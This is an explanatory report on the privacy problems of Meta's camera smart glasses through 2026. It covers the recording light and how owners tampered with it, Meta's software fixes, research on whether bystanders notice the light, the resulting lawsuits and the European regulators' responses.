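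Many of the assistant's functions don't need a camera. Spoken translation, walking directions, emails and general questions require only microphones, speakers and a phone. Meta announced audio-only Ray-Ban glasses in September 2026, as Giret reported from the company's Connect conference in *Meta Announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio and New VR Glasses* (2026). Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) interpreted the camera-free glasses as Meta's answer to privacy concerns. Buyers who mainly want music, calls and a talking assistant can use them to avoid the camera, though people nearby may still object to the microphones. These buyers would lose visual questions and food logging, the functions whose accuracy Meta has done least to demonstrate.

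## The recording light and covert filming, June to August 2026

The capture LED is the only part of the frame that Meta designed for the people around the wearer. By the June 2026 launch, some owners had disabled it, and men had reportedly used the glasses to film women secretly. Meta changed the software twice that summer to make the light harder to defeat, but neither change helps people who don't notice the light or don't know what it means.

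### When the light comes on

The white light blinks for photos and videos and also comes on for livestreams, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short paper on how the company treats people near its glasses. The light was 0.9 millimetres wide on Ray-Ban Stories, and Meta enlarged it to 2 millimetres for the Ray-Ban Meta in 2023.

From five metres away, the two-millimetre light spans about 1.4 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and normal eyesight can resolve detail as fine as about 1 arcminute. Much smaller points, such as stars, are visible if they are bright enough, so the light's visibility depends mainly on its contrast with the surroundings. It is much easier to see in a dim restaurant than on a sunny pavement. Meta said in July 2026 that it had tested the brightness so that people could see the light even during the day, but it does not appear to have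 published the results.

The light also doesn't come on every time the camera is used. Under the policy in the 2025 paper, it comes on when the wearer saves or streams pictures, but can stay off when the assistant uses the camera to answer a question. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta is an exception because its electronics turn the light on whenever the camera is in use.

In the bedroom example, the light would come on if the wearer owned the 2023 model, but on a newer pair it might not, and the half-dressed partner would have no warning. That possibility is hard to reconcile with Meta's assurance after the Swedish investigation that the LED always lights when the camera captures an image. Meta worded its July 2026 promise more carefully. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* pointed out that the company repeatedly limited the promise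 to photos and videos captured "for your gallery".

Meta says it leaves the light off because people stop noticing a signal they see all the time. It also argues that bystanders care more about a picture the wearer might share than about one that helps translate a menu. This argument is less convincing because by default Meta stores the assistant's pictures and contractors may look at them.

If the glasses detect that something is blocking the recording LED, they are supposed to prevent the wearer from taking a photo or starting a video until it is clear. Meta says this check began with its "second generation" of glasses. In the 2025 paper, Meta counts Ray-Ban Stories as the first generation and the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta as the second, so the check is older than the product Meta now calls Gen 2. At the launch, Bosworth said the new Meta Glasses use the same detection technology as the Gen 2,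 according to *Meta’s Very Own Smart Glasses Go on Sale Today for $299*.

### The filming of women without consent

CNN reported on men who staged encounters with women, secretly filmed them and posted the clips online. Security.org, a website that reviews security products, cites that report in its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). TechRadar's *'Our goal is to reach every corner of the market'* mentions other reports of people using the glasses to photograph women illegally. Fortune (2026) covered the secret videos in July, when the glasses were already nicknamed "pervert glasses".

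Some owners had the light disabled. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* describes a "cottage industry" of people who offered this service.

But a man can film a woman he is talking to without tampering with the light. It may blink throughout the conversation, but she still has to notice it, know what it means and react before he has enough footage for a clip. Nobody appears to have published a count of these videos, or of how many people made them with the light working, so we can't tell how much of this filming involves tampering.

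Few smart-glasses wearers seem to make up for the light's weaknesses by consistently telling people that they're recording. In a July 2026 Security.org survey of 103 owners, 4% said they always tell people nearby when they record in public, and 23% said they never do. The sample is small and doesn't represent all American owners.

### Bosworth's comparison with camera phones

During launch week, Bosworth answered reporters' privacy questions by recalling the "controversy about phones having cameras" before smartphones. "There is this social learning thing that has to happen," he said, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*. On this view, people will get used to the glasses and work out when filming with them is acceptable. Bosworth also acknowledged the tampering to TechRadar, calling efforts to prevent it "a cat and mouse game".

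History partly supports him. Camera phones alarmed people in the early 2000s, and many gyms banned them from changing rooms, but most people now tolerate them. People came to accept them partly because they could see when someone was using one. A person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up and aim it, so others can turn away or object, and the person filming learns what they will tolerate. UploadVR, in an article fairly sympathetic to wearers, concedes that a raised phone is a clearer signal than a pair of glasses. A wearer whose filming goes unnoticed gets no objections to learn from.

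Social learning alone also wasn't enough for phones. In 2004 South Korea responded to secret photography by adopting a standard under which camera phones play a shutter sound even on silent. Song's objection that smartphones were useful enough to justify the trade-off applies equally to Bosworth's and Himel's versions of the comparison.

In Meta's favour, phones have no recording light. But Bosworth's claim that Meta "pioneered putting LED on the glasses" is wrong. In 2016, five years before Ray-Ban Stories, Snap's Spectacles had a ring of LEDs that lit up during recording. Meta has also said that action cameras have no such light, but GoPro's cameras have red lights that blink during recording. Unlike Meta's customers, GoPro owners can switch the lights off.

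Gizmodo accepted that no company can dictate social norms, but called the new range "a bit of a cop-out". Meta had announced no stronger protection against tampering, no optional cover for the camera and no change to how it handles users' data. Gizmodo took "social learning" to mean that Meta was leaving the problem to everyone else.

The complaint about tampering was soon out of date. Himel had told Song at the launch that Meta knew of "a handful of ways" people were tampering and that updates would come "really soon". He said Meta had a commercial reason to keep that promise, because if people were uncomfortable around the glasses, "we wouldn't have a business anymore".

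### The July update and the action against sellers

On 7 July, two weeks after the launch, Meta announced that the glasses would disable the camera if they detected that someone had physically tampered with the LED or destroyed it. Until then, the software had checked only whether something was covering the light. The update was mandatory, and Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* identified it as version 26. It also disables the camera on glasses that people had altered before the update, according to Reeves (2026) in *Meta Just Locked Down the Privacy Light*.

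Meta also said it was removing advertisements, posts and Marketplace listings for LED tampering, and that it could ban the accounts responsible. It said it would take legal action against people selling the service, including those who advertise outside Meta's platforms, but the announcement did not name any defendant. Meta's terms of service already prohibited owners from tampering with the light, but that rule is of little use if the company can't tell who has broken it.

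### The August update

After the July update, the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light, as Android Authority explained in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). On 27 August Himel announced on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, that the camera would now stop if the wearer covered the light during a recording. Bell (2026), in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*, counted the change as Meta's second privacy update in less than two months.

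The gap is surprising because Meta said in 2025 that its protection disabled capture if someone covered the LED while "actively capturing photos or videos". Most readers would have assumed that this included covering it partway through a video.

Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, suggests why engineers might have settled for a single check. Repeated checks use power from a tiny battery, and spacing them out lets the glasses record more footage after the wearer covers the light. The glasses record 30 frames a second, so a check every half-second would allow up to 15 frames after the light was covered, and a check every five seconds would allow up to 150. These intervals are invented because Meta has not published the real one.

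It is also not entirely clear which glasses got each change.

| Protection | Date | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Camera won't start if something covers the light | From 2023 | Ray-Ban Meta and later models |
| Camera shuts off if someone has altered or destroyed the light | Announced 7 July 2026 | Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta and Meta Glasses |
| Recording stops if the wearer covers the light midway | Announced 27 August 2026 | Meta did not specify |

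Road to VR listed all the Ray-Ban Meta models for the July update, while Reeves listed only the "second-generation" ones. These accounts may agree, since Meta counts the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta as second-generation and Reeves may have done the same. Kuo noted that Meta had not said whether the August update works the same way on the Ray-Ban, Oakley and own-brand glasses. All three lines had received the July update, so they probably received this one too.

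### How many owners tampered

*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs by 1 September. Himel estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1% of all the glasses Meta had sold. For the 7 million pairs from 2025 alone, 0.1% would be 7,000.

Himel also argued on Threads that "only a tiny minority" try to get around the protections, and that how far they go shows that Meta's efforts are working. The estimate supports the first claim, though Meta can count only the tampering its software detects. Kuo disputed the second, citing an August Engadget report that the glasses still missed at least one cheap workaround. A few owners can also do a lot of harm, since one man who films strangers for social media may film hundreds of people. The estimate also leaves out anyone who films people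 covertly with the light working.

Kuo's broader criticism is that the check runs on a device held by the person it is supposed to restrain, who has plenty of time to look for a way around it. Himel more or less agrees, telling Capelouto, "I don’t think we’ll ever be done."

### Whether people notice the light

Even a light that nobody can disable is useful only if people see it and understand it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 525 people in mainland China. Of these, 293 answered as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered LEDs sufficient. Their main complaints were fairly evenly spread:

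| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Means nothing to people who don't know about it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Easy to block deliberately | 41.3% | 30.6% |

Before asking these questions, the researchers showed respondents photographs of where the light is and explained what it signals. Strangers on the street get no such explanation, so they probably understand the light less well. The sample was also highly educated, with more than 80% holding a degree, and attitudes may differ outside China. Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the poor rating. People who knew more about smart glasses rated the light higher, but even current users rated it only around the middle of the scale.

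In the 2024 study *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, 15 people who wore camera glasses in daily life thought that glare, distance and unfamiliarity kept others from noticing the recording light. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) includes the study in its review of the field.

A person looking elsewhere can miss even a very large signal. In *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) asked eight people familiar with the privacy risks of such devices to design better indicators, then had seven students rate the designs for situations such as reading in a park or filling out a form at a bank. Two designs relied only on a screen across the front of the device, and one of these would display a bright message such as "Recording in Progress". Although the screens would be far more conspicuous than Meta's LED, the students rated them poorly for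 situations in which a bystander was distracted. In sensitive situations, they preferred combinations of light, sound and phone alerts. The low ratings are unsurprising, since someone reading a book could easily miss a light, but the seven students were only a quarter of the 28 the researchers had calculated they needed, and they rated written descriptions rather than working devices.

Many people also doubt that they could spot the glasses, and someone who mistakes them for ordinary Wayfarers has no reason to look for a light in the corner of the frames. In Security.org's July 2026 survey of 1,096 American adults, 20% were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses in public and 22% were not at all confident. Two-thirds of people under 30 were at least somewhat confident, compared with 29% of those aged 60 and over.

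All four studies collected opinions, and none measured how often people notice a blinking LED on a real pair of glasses, which is the most important figure for judging Meta's safeguard. Researchers could find out without much difficulty by having someone in working glasses film volunteers during an unrelated task, then asking them what they had noticed. Meta says it did "significant testing" of the brightness and the blinking, so it may already have useful data.

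Meta began a campaign to help people understand the light alongside the August update. According to Kuo, the first billboard, in Los Angeles, included the line "The light lets everyone around you know when you do", meaning when the wearer captures the moment. The campaign should help some people recognise the signal, but it could also mislead them. Someone who learns that a blinking light means the camera is on may conclude that a dark one means it is off, even though Meta's policy allows the assistant to take pictures while the light is dark.

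### The "super sensing" prototype

On 9 July, two days after Meta announced the first update, the Financial Times reported that the company was testing glasses that record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Wearers could later ask the assistant where they had left their keys or what someone had said at lunch. Staff called this "super sensing". *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises the report.

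Such a device makes a recording light almost meaningless. The light is informative because it is usually off, so when it blinks, people can tell that the wearer has just started recording. If the glasses took a photo every five seconds for 12 hours, the light would have to signal 8,640 photos. It would effectively blink all day, showing only that the glasses were switched on, and nobody could tell when the wearer began filming on purpose. If the light stayed off for automatic capture, it would still mark deliberate recordings, but people nearby would have no sign that the glasses were photographing them and recording what they said.

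Meta executives had discussed leaving the recording light off, according to the Financial Times. Reeves goes further, saying there was no plan to turn the light on and executives did not want it lit. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the plans could still change.

Meta could use a dim, steady colour to show that the glasses are sensing and keep the blinking white light for filming, which would avoid both constant blinking and having no light at all. One design that Wang and colleagues tested has a ring of LEDs around the camera that turns white for video, green for AI and orange for livestreaming. People would have to learn the colours, and many would ignore the steady one, but bystanders who wanted to know whether the glasses were sensing could check.

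The Financial Times also reported that Meta might upload only information extracted from photos and audio, without keeping the raw files. This would prevent anyone from watching the original footage, which matters given what the annotators in Nairobi described. But Biometric Update argued that extracted data could still describe people's conversations, relationships and routines. A note that a colleague mentioned a cancer diagnosis at lunch is just as private as the recording it came from and much easier to search. Adding face recognition such as NameTag would attach names to this data. Himel told Capelouto in September that face recognition is "not something we’re looking to do right now".

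Meta has confirmed little about the prototype. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company doesn't comment on internal prototypes, but pointed to its Aria research glasses, which she said help people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work". Reeves reported that two devices codenamed Aperol and Bellini were due in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta had not confirmed either device, and as of July it had announced no plan to release super sensing.

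Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a cynic might see the July update as a distraction from the reporting on the prototype. This seems unlikely, because Himel had promised the update in June and the tampering was reason enough for it. But the update does conflict with the prototype, since Meta was disabling customers' cameras to protect a light that it was considering leaving off in a future product.

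### Sounds, covers and frames without cameras

The most popular addition to the light in the Chinese survey was a sound, which 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers favoured. Meta's glasses already make a shutter sound for the wearer, but Meta says it is "simply not practical" to make it audible at a distance. That is a fair point about a busy street, but a woman being secretly filmed in conversation may be only a metre away, close enough to hear a modest click. Manufacturers already build such a sound into mass-market phones in South Korea.

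Video is harder because the sound would have to repeat for people who arrive late. It would also annoy people at a concert or a school play. When Wang and colleagues interviewed 10 researchers and designers and 10 experienced users, both groups gave sound alerts middling ratings, and one user called a loud voice during photography "so awkward". But half of the researchers and designers chose sound for quieter, less crowded places such as meeting rooms. Some awkwardness might be useful, since it would discourage people from filming where others would mind.

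A sound is no more tamper-proof than a light unless the device can confirm that it played. Kuo describes an Apple patent application, published in August 2026, for a way to do this. A secure processor generates the sound, and a separate secure microphone checks that it was audible. Kuo considers this stronger than Meta's approach because it relies less on the wearer's good faith. The application doesn't mean that Apple will sell such a product.

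A closed physical cover over the lens shows that the camera can't see anything, whereas a dark LED may mean that the camera is off, that someone has disabled the light or that the assistant is using the camera. In an earlier study by Koelle and colleagues, which Bukhari and colleagues cite, participants strongly preferred shutters to LEDs for this reason. A cover would suit considerate wearers, such as a parent at a swimming pool who needs prescription lenses but not a camera. It wouldn't stop a wearer who leaves it open on purpose, and wearers would have to open it before every visual query. It would also have to be a conspicuous colour for people to see it from across a room.

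Some alternatives would not depend on the wearer being considerate. Geofencing automatically disables recording in places such as changing rooms. Of the 12 measures that Wang and colleagues tested, it got the highest privacy ratings, 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and designers and 6.0 from the users. It would prevent some of the worst recordings even if nobody noticed the glasses. But satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another, and a mistake would disable the camera for someone with a legitimate use for it. Alerts sent to nearby phones would reach people who were looking elsewhere, but the interviewees rated the social acceptability of these alerts at only 3.45 out of 7.

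*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes BystandARIA, an experimental system that lets bystanders use an LED to signal whether software should blur their faces. Bystanders must carry equipment in case they meet someone wearing camera glasses. In the Chinese interviews, one user criticized a similar idea as "transferring the burden to the victim".

Frames without a camera, such as the Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses that Meta announced in September, can't be used for covert filming. They could also spare their owners trouble at some venues that now ban camera glasses. But they won't necessarily reassure other people. In Security.org's survey, most people were not very confident that they could tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, and it is even harder to tell whether smart glasses have a camera.

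## Lawsuits, regulators and bans, March to December 2026

Buyers sued Meta five days after the Swedish investigation appeared. By October 2026, bystanders, parents and a man who said his glasses had recorded him unprompted had also sued. All the American cases are proposed class actions, in which a few named people ask to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether Meta broke the law with its glasses, so the plaintiffs' claims about its conduct remain allegations unless Meta or someone else has confirmed them.

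### The buyers' suit of March

On 4 March, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta and Luxottica of America, part of EssilorLuxottica, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bartone had bought her glasses on Meta's website and Canu had bought his at Sunglass Hut. They objected mainly to the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you", which Meta used while contractors in Kenya were looking at some customers' pictures.

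MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* points out that the two sued mainly as customers, claiming that Meta had misled them, rather than for invasion of privacy. In a false advertising case, buyers generally have to show that a claim would mislead a reasonable person, that they relied on it and that it cost them money. They don't have to prove that an annotator saw a picture of them, which few owners could do.

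The plaintiffs' loss is whatever extra they paid because they believed Meta's privacy promise, which may be hard to establish. Meta charged $299 for camera glasses in 2021 and again in 2023, so its privacy marketing did not visibly raise the price. Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) notes that sales tripled in 2025 as Meta repeated its message, but Meta also improved the hardware that year. Lawyers in such cases often commission surveys of what people would pay for the same product without the promise.

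Bartone and Canu also alleged that Meta gave owners no way to use the assistant without exposing themselves to human review. They said anyone who objected was left with "a $299 to $799 pair of sunglass frames" and no smart functions. They were right that there was no opt-out but exaggerated the effect, since the glasses still take photos and play music without the assistant. The opt-out that Meta added in September weakens the argument for a court order governing its future conduct, but a claim for damages would survive because the change does not compensate people who bought the glasses in 2025.

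Besides damages, the plaintiffs want the court to stop the disputed marketing and make the companies pay for advertisements correcting it.

Meta first responded that it had disclosed human review to users. A spokesperson said in March that contractors sometimes review what users share with Meta AI, "as stated in our privacy policy", according to Fortune. MediaLaws found that the passage on human review in Meta's supplementary policy covered voice services and did not mention pictures or video. If Meta has no better disclosure to show the court, this is a serious problem, because even a buyer who read the passage would not have learned that a stranger might look at pictures taken with the glasses.

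The plaintiffs' case has a weakness too, because their lawyers exaggerated how often strangers received snippets of users' lives. They wrote that this happened "each time users activated the device", but reviewers never receive gallery photos and receive only a portion of the assistant's answers. The exaggeration may not matter at first, because when a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

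### Seven more suits and the wiretapping theory

Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses* lists eight class actions filed in the same district in March, including Bartone's. Two also named Sama, the annotators' employer, as a defendant. On 26 March, Clarkson expanded the Bartone case to 19 plaintiffs and split the people they represent into purchasers, whom Meta allegedly deceived, and users, whose private moments it allegedly intercepted.

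"Intercepted" is a term from wiretapping law, which other plaintiffs had already invoked. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026) reported that Peter Canady sued on 11 March under federal and state wiretapping laws. The federal law prohibits using a device to intercept a private communication unless one party to the conversation consents. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent, and lets victims recover $5,000 per violation even if they lost no money.

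The theory is harder to apply when a wearer asks the assistant about a houseplant, because the wearer is talking to Meta, and someone who receives a message doesn't normally intercept it. Canady's side would have to argue that the contractors were uninvited third parties, or that the wearer never meant to send the message.

The bedroom example fits the theory better, because the wearer is talking to their partner and the company is listening uninvited. But wiretapping law protects speech and messages, so a partner who said nothing while being photographed would probably need to sue for invasion of privacy instead. That generally requires showing that the intrusion was highly offensive and happened where the victim could reasonably expect privacy.

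By 20 June no court had found Meta liable, certified a class or approved a settlement in the Bartone case, according to OpenClassActions' *Meta Ray-Ban & Oakley AI Glasses Privacy Class Action*.

### Bystanders join in August

MediaLaws mentions an annotator's account of a woman who undressed in front of her partner's glasses, which he had left on a bedside table. She did not know they were recording. Bartone and Canu used the account in their March complaint, where it was among the worst cases, but the suit could do nothing for the woman unless she had bought a pair herself.

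On 31 August the plaintiffs amended the complaint again to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses. Ryan Clarkson, the law firm's founder, said many such people had contacted it (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). The plaintiffs now argue that even bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be filmed cannot have agreed to how Meta might use the recording, because Meta has never told bystanders that it might store it, show it to workers overseas and use it to improve AI. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them."

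The consent argument is a good one. A blinking light can show people that a camera is recording, but it can't inform them about Nairobi. Bystanders without a Meta account also have an advantage over owners, because they never accepted Meta's terms. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September a California federal judge dismissed a different suit, over voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened an account.

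Bystanders will find it much harder to show that they belong in the case. Most people who appear in a visual query never find out. To identify them from the stored pictures, someone might have to run face recognition on the images they want Meta to delete. American law also gives people little protection from being filmed on a public street, so the woman in the bedroom has a far stronger claim than a passer-by.

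The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asked whether a product "designed for privacy" is supposed to protect the wearer's privacy or everyone else's. Its lawyers wrote about the subject again in October, in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. By then, the buyers' case had become a consolidated suit. No court appears to have ruled on the bystanders' claims by early December.

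### The faceprint suit of 4 September

In the next case, Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and his son, along with Jeremy Wahl of California and his daughter, sued Meta in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. They allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, the unreleased face-recognition feature, without the written consent that Illinois requires. They make similar allegations about Emu and Muse Image, two of Meta's image-generating models.

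The proposed national class would include people in the United States whose images anyone had uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since 4 September 2021, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Wexler Boley & Elgersma, 2026). The plaintiffs also rely on California's right to privacy and its rule against using a person's likeness commercially without permission.

Researchers had shown in June that the companion app contained working recognition software. The lawsuit alleges that Meta also made faceprints from people's uploaded photos so that the glasses could identify them. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* quotes WIRED's report that the faceprint database on the phone was "currently configured to receive updates from Meta". This makes it more likely that Meta planned to supply some of the faceprints itself, but it doesn't show that Meta had made any or that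 it would have used Instagram pictures to make them.

The plaintiffs also have an argument that doesn't depend on such a database. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports their claim that training on photos of faces leaves information about people's identities inside the model. This is difficult to prove for any one person, because training blends the effects of many pictures. But engineers training a face recogniser must convert each photo into a list of numbers, at least briefly. If Meta trained NameTag on a photo of Alvarez's son, it probably computed something very like his faceprint, and the court may have to decide whether a list that exists only during training counts as "collected".

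### What an Illinois violation costs

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation.

Suppose a company negligently made faceprints from 40 photos of the same boy. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, which would make the company liable for $40,000 (40 × $1,000). In August 2024 the state changed the law so that repeated collection from one person by the same method counts as one violation. Under the amended law, the boy could recover $1,000, or $5,000 if the company was reckless.

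If the company had done the same to a million Illinois residents, total damages under the newer rule would be $1 billion for negligence and $5 billion for recklessness. Judges may award less, and most large cases settle for a fraction of the maximum. Still, potential damages this large explain why Illinois's law worries technology companies more than many rules that sound stricter.

### Meta's two replies

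Meta told WIRED that the suit was "without merit" and that it had been transparent about how it uses people's information to build AI. In November it asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss what is evidently this case on two grounds, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*.

Meta first argued that the plaintiffs could not show it had used their particular photos. That is probably true, but only Meta knows what it trained on, and plaintiffs normally get access to such records only if their case survives this stage. Meta's argument would be much more persuasive if the company had said it used no Facebook or Instagram photos for NameTag.

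Meta also said that BIPA does not apply to it because it owns a financial services company. The act exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, along with their affiliates. Federal judges in Illinois have already applied the exemption to universities because they handle student loans. If the judge accepts Meta's argument, many large companies with a payments subsidiary could also be exempt, which seems to conflict with the act's purpose.

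Apple won in 2022 by arguing that face data on a customer's phone belongs to the customer. That argument would help Meta less here, because the plaintiffs are suing over photos on Meta's own services. The court appears not to have ruled on Meta's request by early December.

### More than 70 people, and a claim that the glasses are defective

On 18 September the Los Angeles Times reported a suit by more than 70 people. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as users who allege that the glasses captured intimate or sensitive footage of them and exposed it to paid reviewers abroad. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) describes them as people who had bought the glasses and been recorded with them.

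This may not have been a new case. The buyers' suit had grown in August to include dozens of plaintiffs as well as the bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. The allegations about overseas reviewers are the same, so some of the September coverage may describe the amended complaint under another name. Meta does not appear to have responded separately.

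*New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping and product defect claims. The product defect claim treats the glasses themselves as dangerously faulty. The plaintiffs in the Bartone case had already called them "an unreasonably dangerous product", arguing that they send recordings from people's homes to poorly supervised contractors.

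This theory is attractive for bystanders because California courts have allowed people injured by a defective product to sue its manufacturer since the 1960s, even if they never bought it. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, for example, can sue the carmaker. But the injury in those cases is normally physical, and a judge may well decide that a loss of privacy belongs under privacy law. Sellers was writing for the insurance trade, where the distinction matters because insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI.

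### The October suit over recordings nobody asked for

In October a user sued Meta in a California federal court, alleging that his glasses had recorded several of his conversations although he had not spoken the trigger words (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). The plaintiffs in Lowey Dannenberg's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) had made a similar allegation in March, saying that the glasses captured material without the wearer triggering the recording function.

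The basic allegation is easy to believe, because Meta accepts in its own voice privacy notice that the assistant sometimes wakes by accident, and provides for deleting those recordings. Intent is the harder issue, since the federal and Californian wiretapping laws both cover intentional recording. Meta can argue that a recording triggered by "Hey, met a" is a mistake. The plaintiff could reply that Meta knew its wake-word detector would sometimes misfire, chose how sensitive to make it and kept the resulting recordings for up to 90 days.

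The reply seems stronger on storage than on recording, because Meta decides how long to keep a conversation once it has recognised the error. Much will depend on how often the glasses activated by mistake and how soon Meta's systems detected it, and Meta has published neither figure. Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to this suit, which was still at an early stage in December.

### Who can use which theory

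| Legal theory | Wearer | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising | Fits someone who bought the glasses after seeing the privacy promise | Poor fit, because a bystander bought nothing |
| Wiretapping | Fits conversations recorded by mistake, but hardly a question put to the assistant | Fits recorded speech, especially in California, but not a silent picture |
| Invasion of privacy | Possible, though Meta will say the wearer agreed to its terms | Strong in a bedroom, weak on a public street |
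| Product defect | Possible, if a court accepts lost privacy as an injury | The same, and no purchase is necessary |
| BIPA | Only if Meta took a faceprint without written consent | The same, and no account is necessary |

None of these cases is known to name the $299 models. The amended complaint of 26 March lists nine products, all with Ray-Ban or Oakley branding, and predates the launch of Meta Glasses by three months. The earlier complaint gives a price range of "$299 to $799", but this refers to the older models. The August amendment came after the launch, so it could have added the new frames. Some news stories since then have used "Meta Glasses" for every model, which makes the new line seem more involved in the cases than it is.

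Buyers of an Adventurer or a Fury may also be part of the dispute. Their glasses use the same assistant and servers, so a court order about human review would probably affect them. Their claim to have been misled is weaker, because by June the Swedish investigation had been in the news for four months.

### Regulators in Europe and Kenya

European authorities can act without proof of financial loss. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) called the Swedish allegations "concerning" and wrote to Meta asking how it was meeting its obligations. Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open?* quotes the ICO as saying that smart glasses "should put users in control", a reasonable demand that does nothing to protect bystanders.

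Ireland's Data Protection Commission had also written to Meta by early March. It has more power over the company because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. It leads on most EU complaints about Meta and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

Stephenson Harwood notes that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had sent Meta formal questions about the glasses before the investigation. In September 2021, the Garante and the Irish commission said Facebook had not shown them that field tests proved the first model's recording light gave people effective notice. Meta has since made the light bigger.

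Members of the European Parliament put a written question to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws but leaves most enforcement of data protection to national regulators. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed many complaints against Meta, argued that the company should need explicit consent before training AI on people's data from the glasses.

The law on noyb's point is unsettled. In May 2025 a German appeals court refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interest" instead of consent. But Meta had told those users about the training and let them object. Someone who appears in a visual query gets no notice and no chance to object, so noyb has a better case against the glasses than it had against training on the posts.

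Kenya also has grounds to investigate, since the annotators worked there. A national commissioner enforces its Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers companies that process personal data in the country, regardless of who is in the pictures. European law also requires a company that sends Europeans' data to a country such as Kenya to ensure that the data remains protected. MediaLaws questioned whether Sama's operation would meet that standard.

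As of early December, no regulator appears to have announced a fine or formal finding against Meta over the glasses. Such investigations often take years, so this is not evidence that Meta complied.

### Filming in public under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recognisable picture of a person as personal data. Anyone who collects such data normally needs a legal basis and has to tell the person they are collecting it. These rules would be impractical for a tourist photographing a crowd at Rome's Trevi Fountain, so the regulation exempts "purely personal or household" activity.

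The European Court of Justice has read that exemption narrowly. In 2014 it ruled on the case of František Ryneš, a Czech man who had put up a camera after someone broke his windows. The camera filmed part of the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held that Ryneš could not rely on the household exemption because the camera covered public space, but that he might still have a legitimate interest in protecting his home.

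Glasses worn on the street also film public space, so on a strict reading the wearer would have the same duties as Ryneš. But his camera filmed the same spot continuously, unlike a tourist taking a holiday photo, and regulators do not generally pursue tourists. A wearer who takes an occasional picture and keeps it is probably safe, but one who records everybody on a train for an hour is in a much weaker legal position.

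The same court held in 2003 that posting personal data online where anyone can see it is not a household activity. So a man who films a woman without her knowledge and posts the clip publicly can't use the household exemption, whatever kind of camera he uses.

Meta can't use the household exemption either. Under the GDPR's introduction, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for people's household activities. When a wearer in Paris asks the assistant about a café, the wearer may be exempt, but Meta still needs a lawful reason to process the faces at the next table. On paper, this makes European law better suited than American consumer law to protecting bystanders. It has been less useful in practice because bystanders who don't know about the picture are unlikely to complain.

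### Bans in courts, on ships and at work

Many places can restrict camera glasses under rules that predate them. American federal courts prohibit photography during criminal proceedings, and England has banned it in court since 1925. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, members of his party arrived wearing Meta's smart glasses. The judge warned that anyone who had recorded with smart glasses would be in contempt unless they deleted the footage.

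Some businesses have written new rules. MSC Cruises, for example, bans smart glasses from the public areas of its ships if they can record. Schools and exam halls have another reason to ban the glasses, because a pupil wearing them could ask the assistant for answers.

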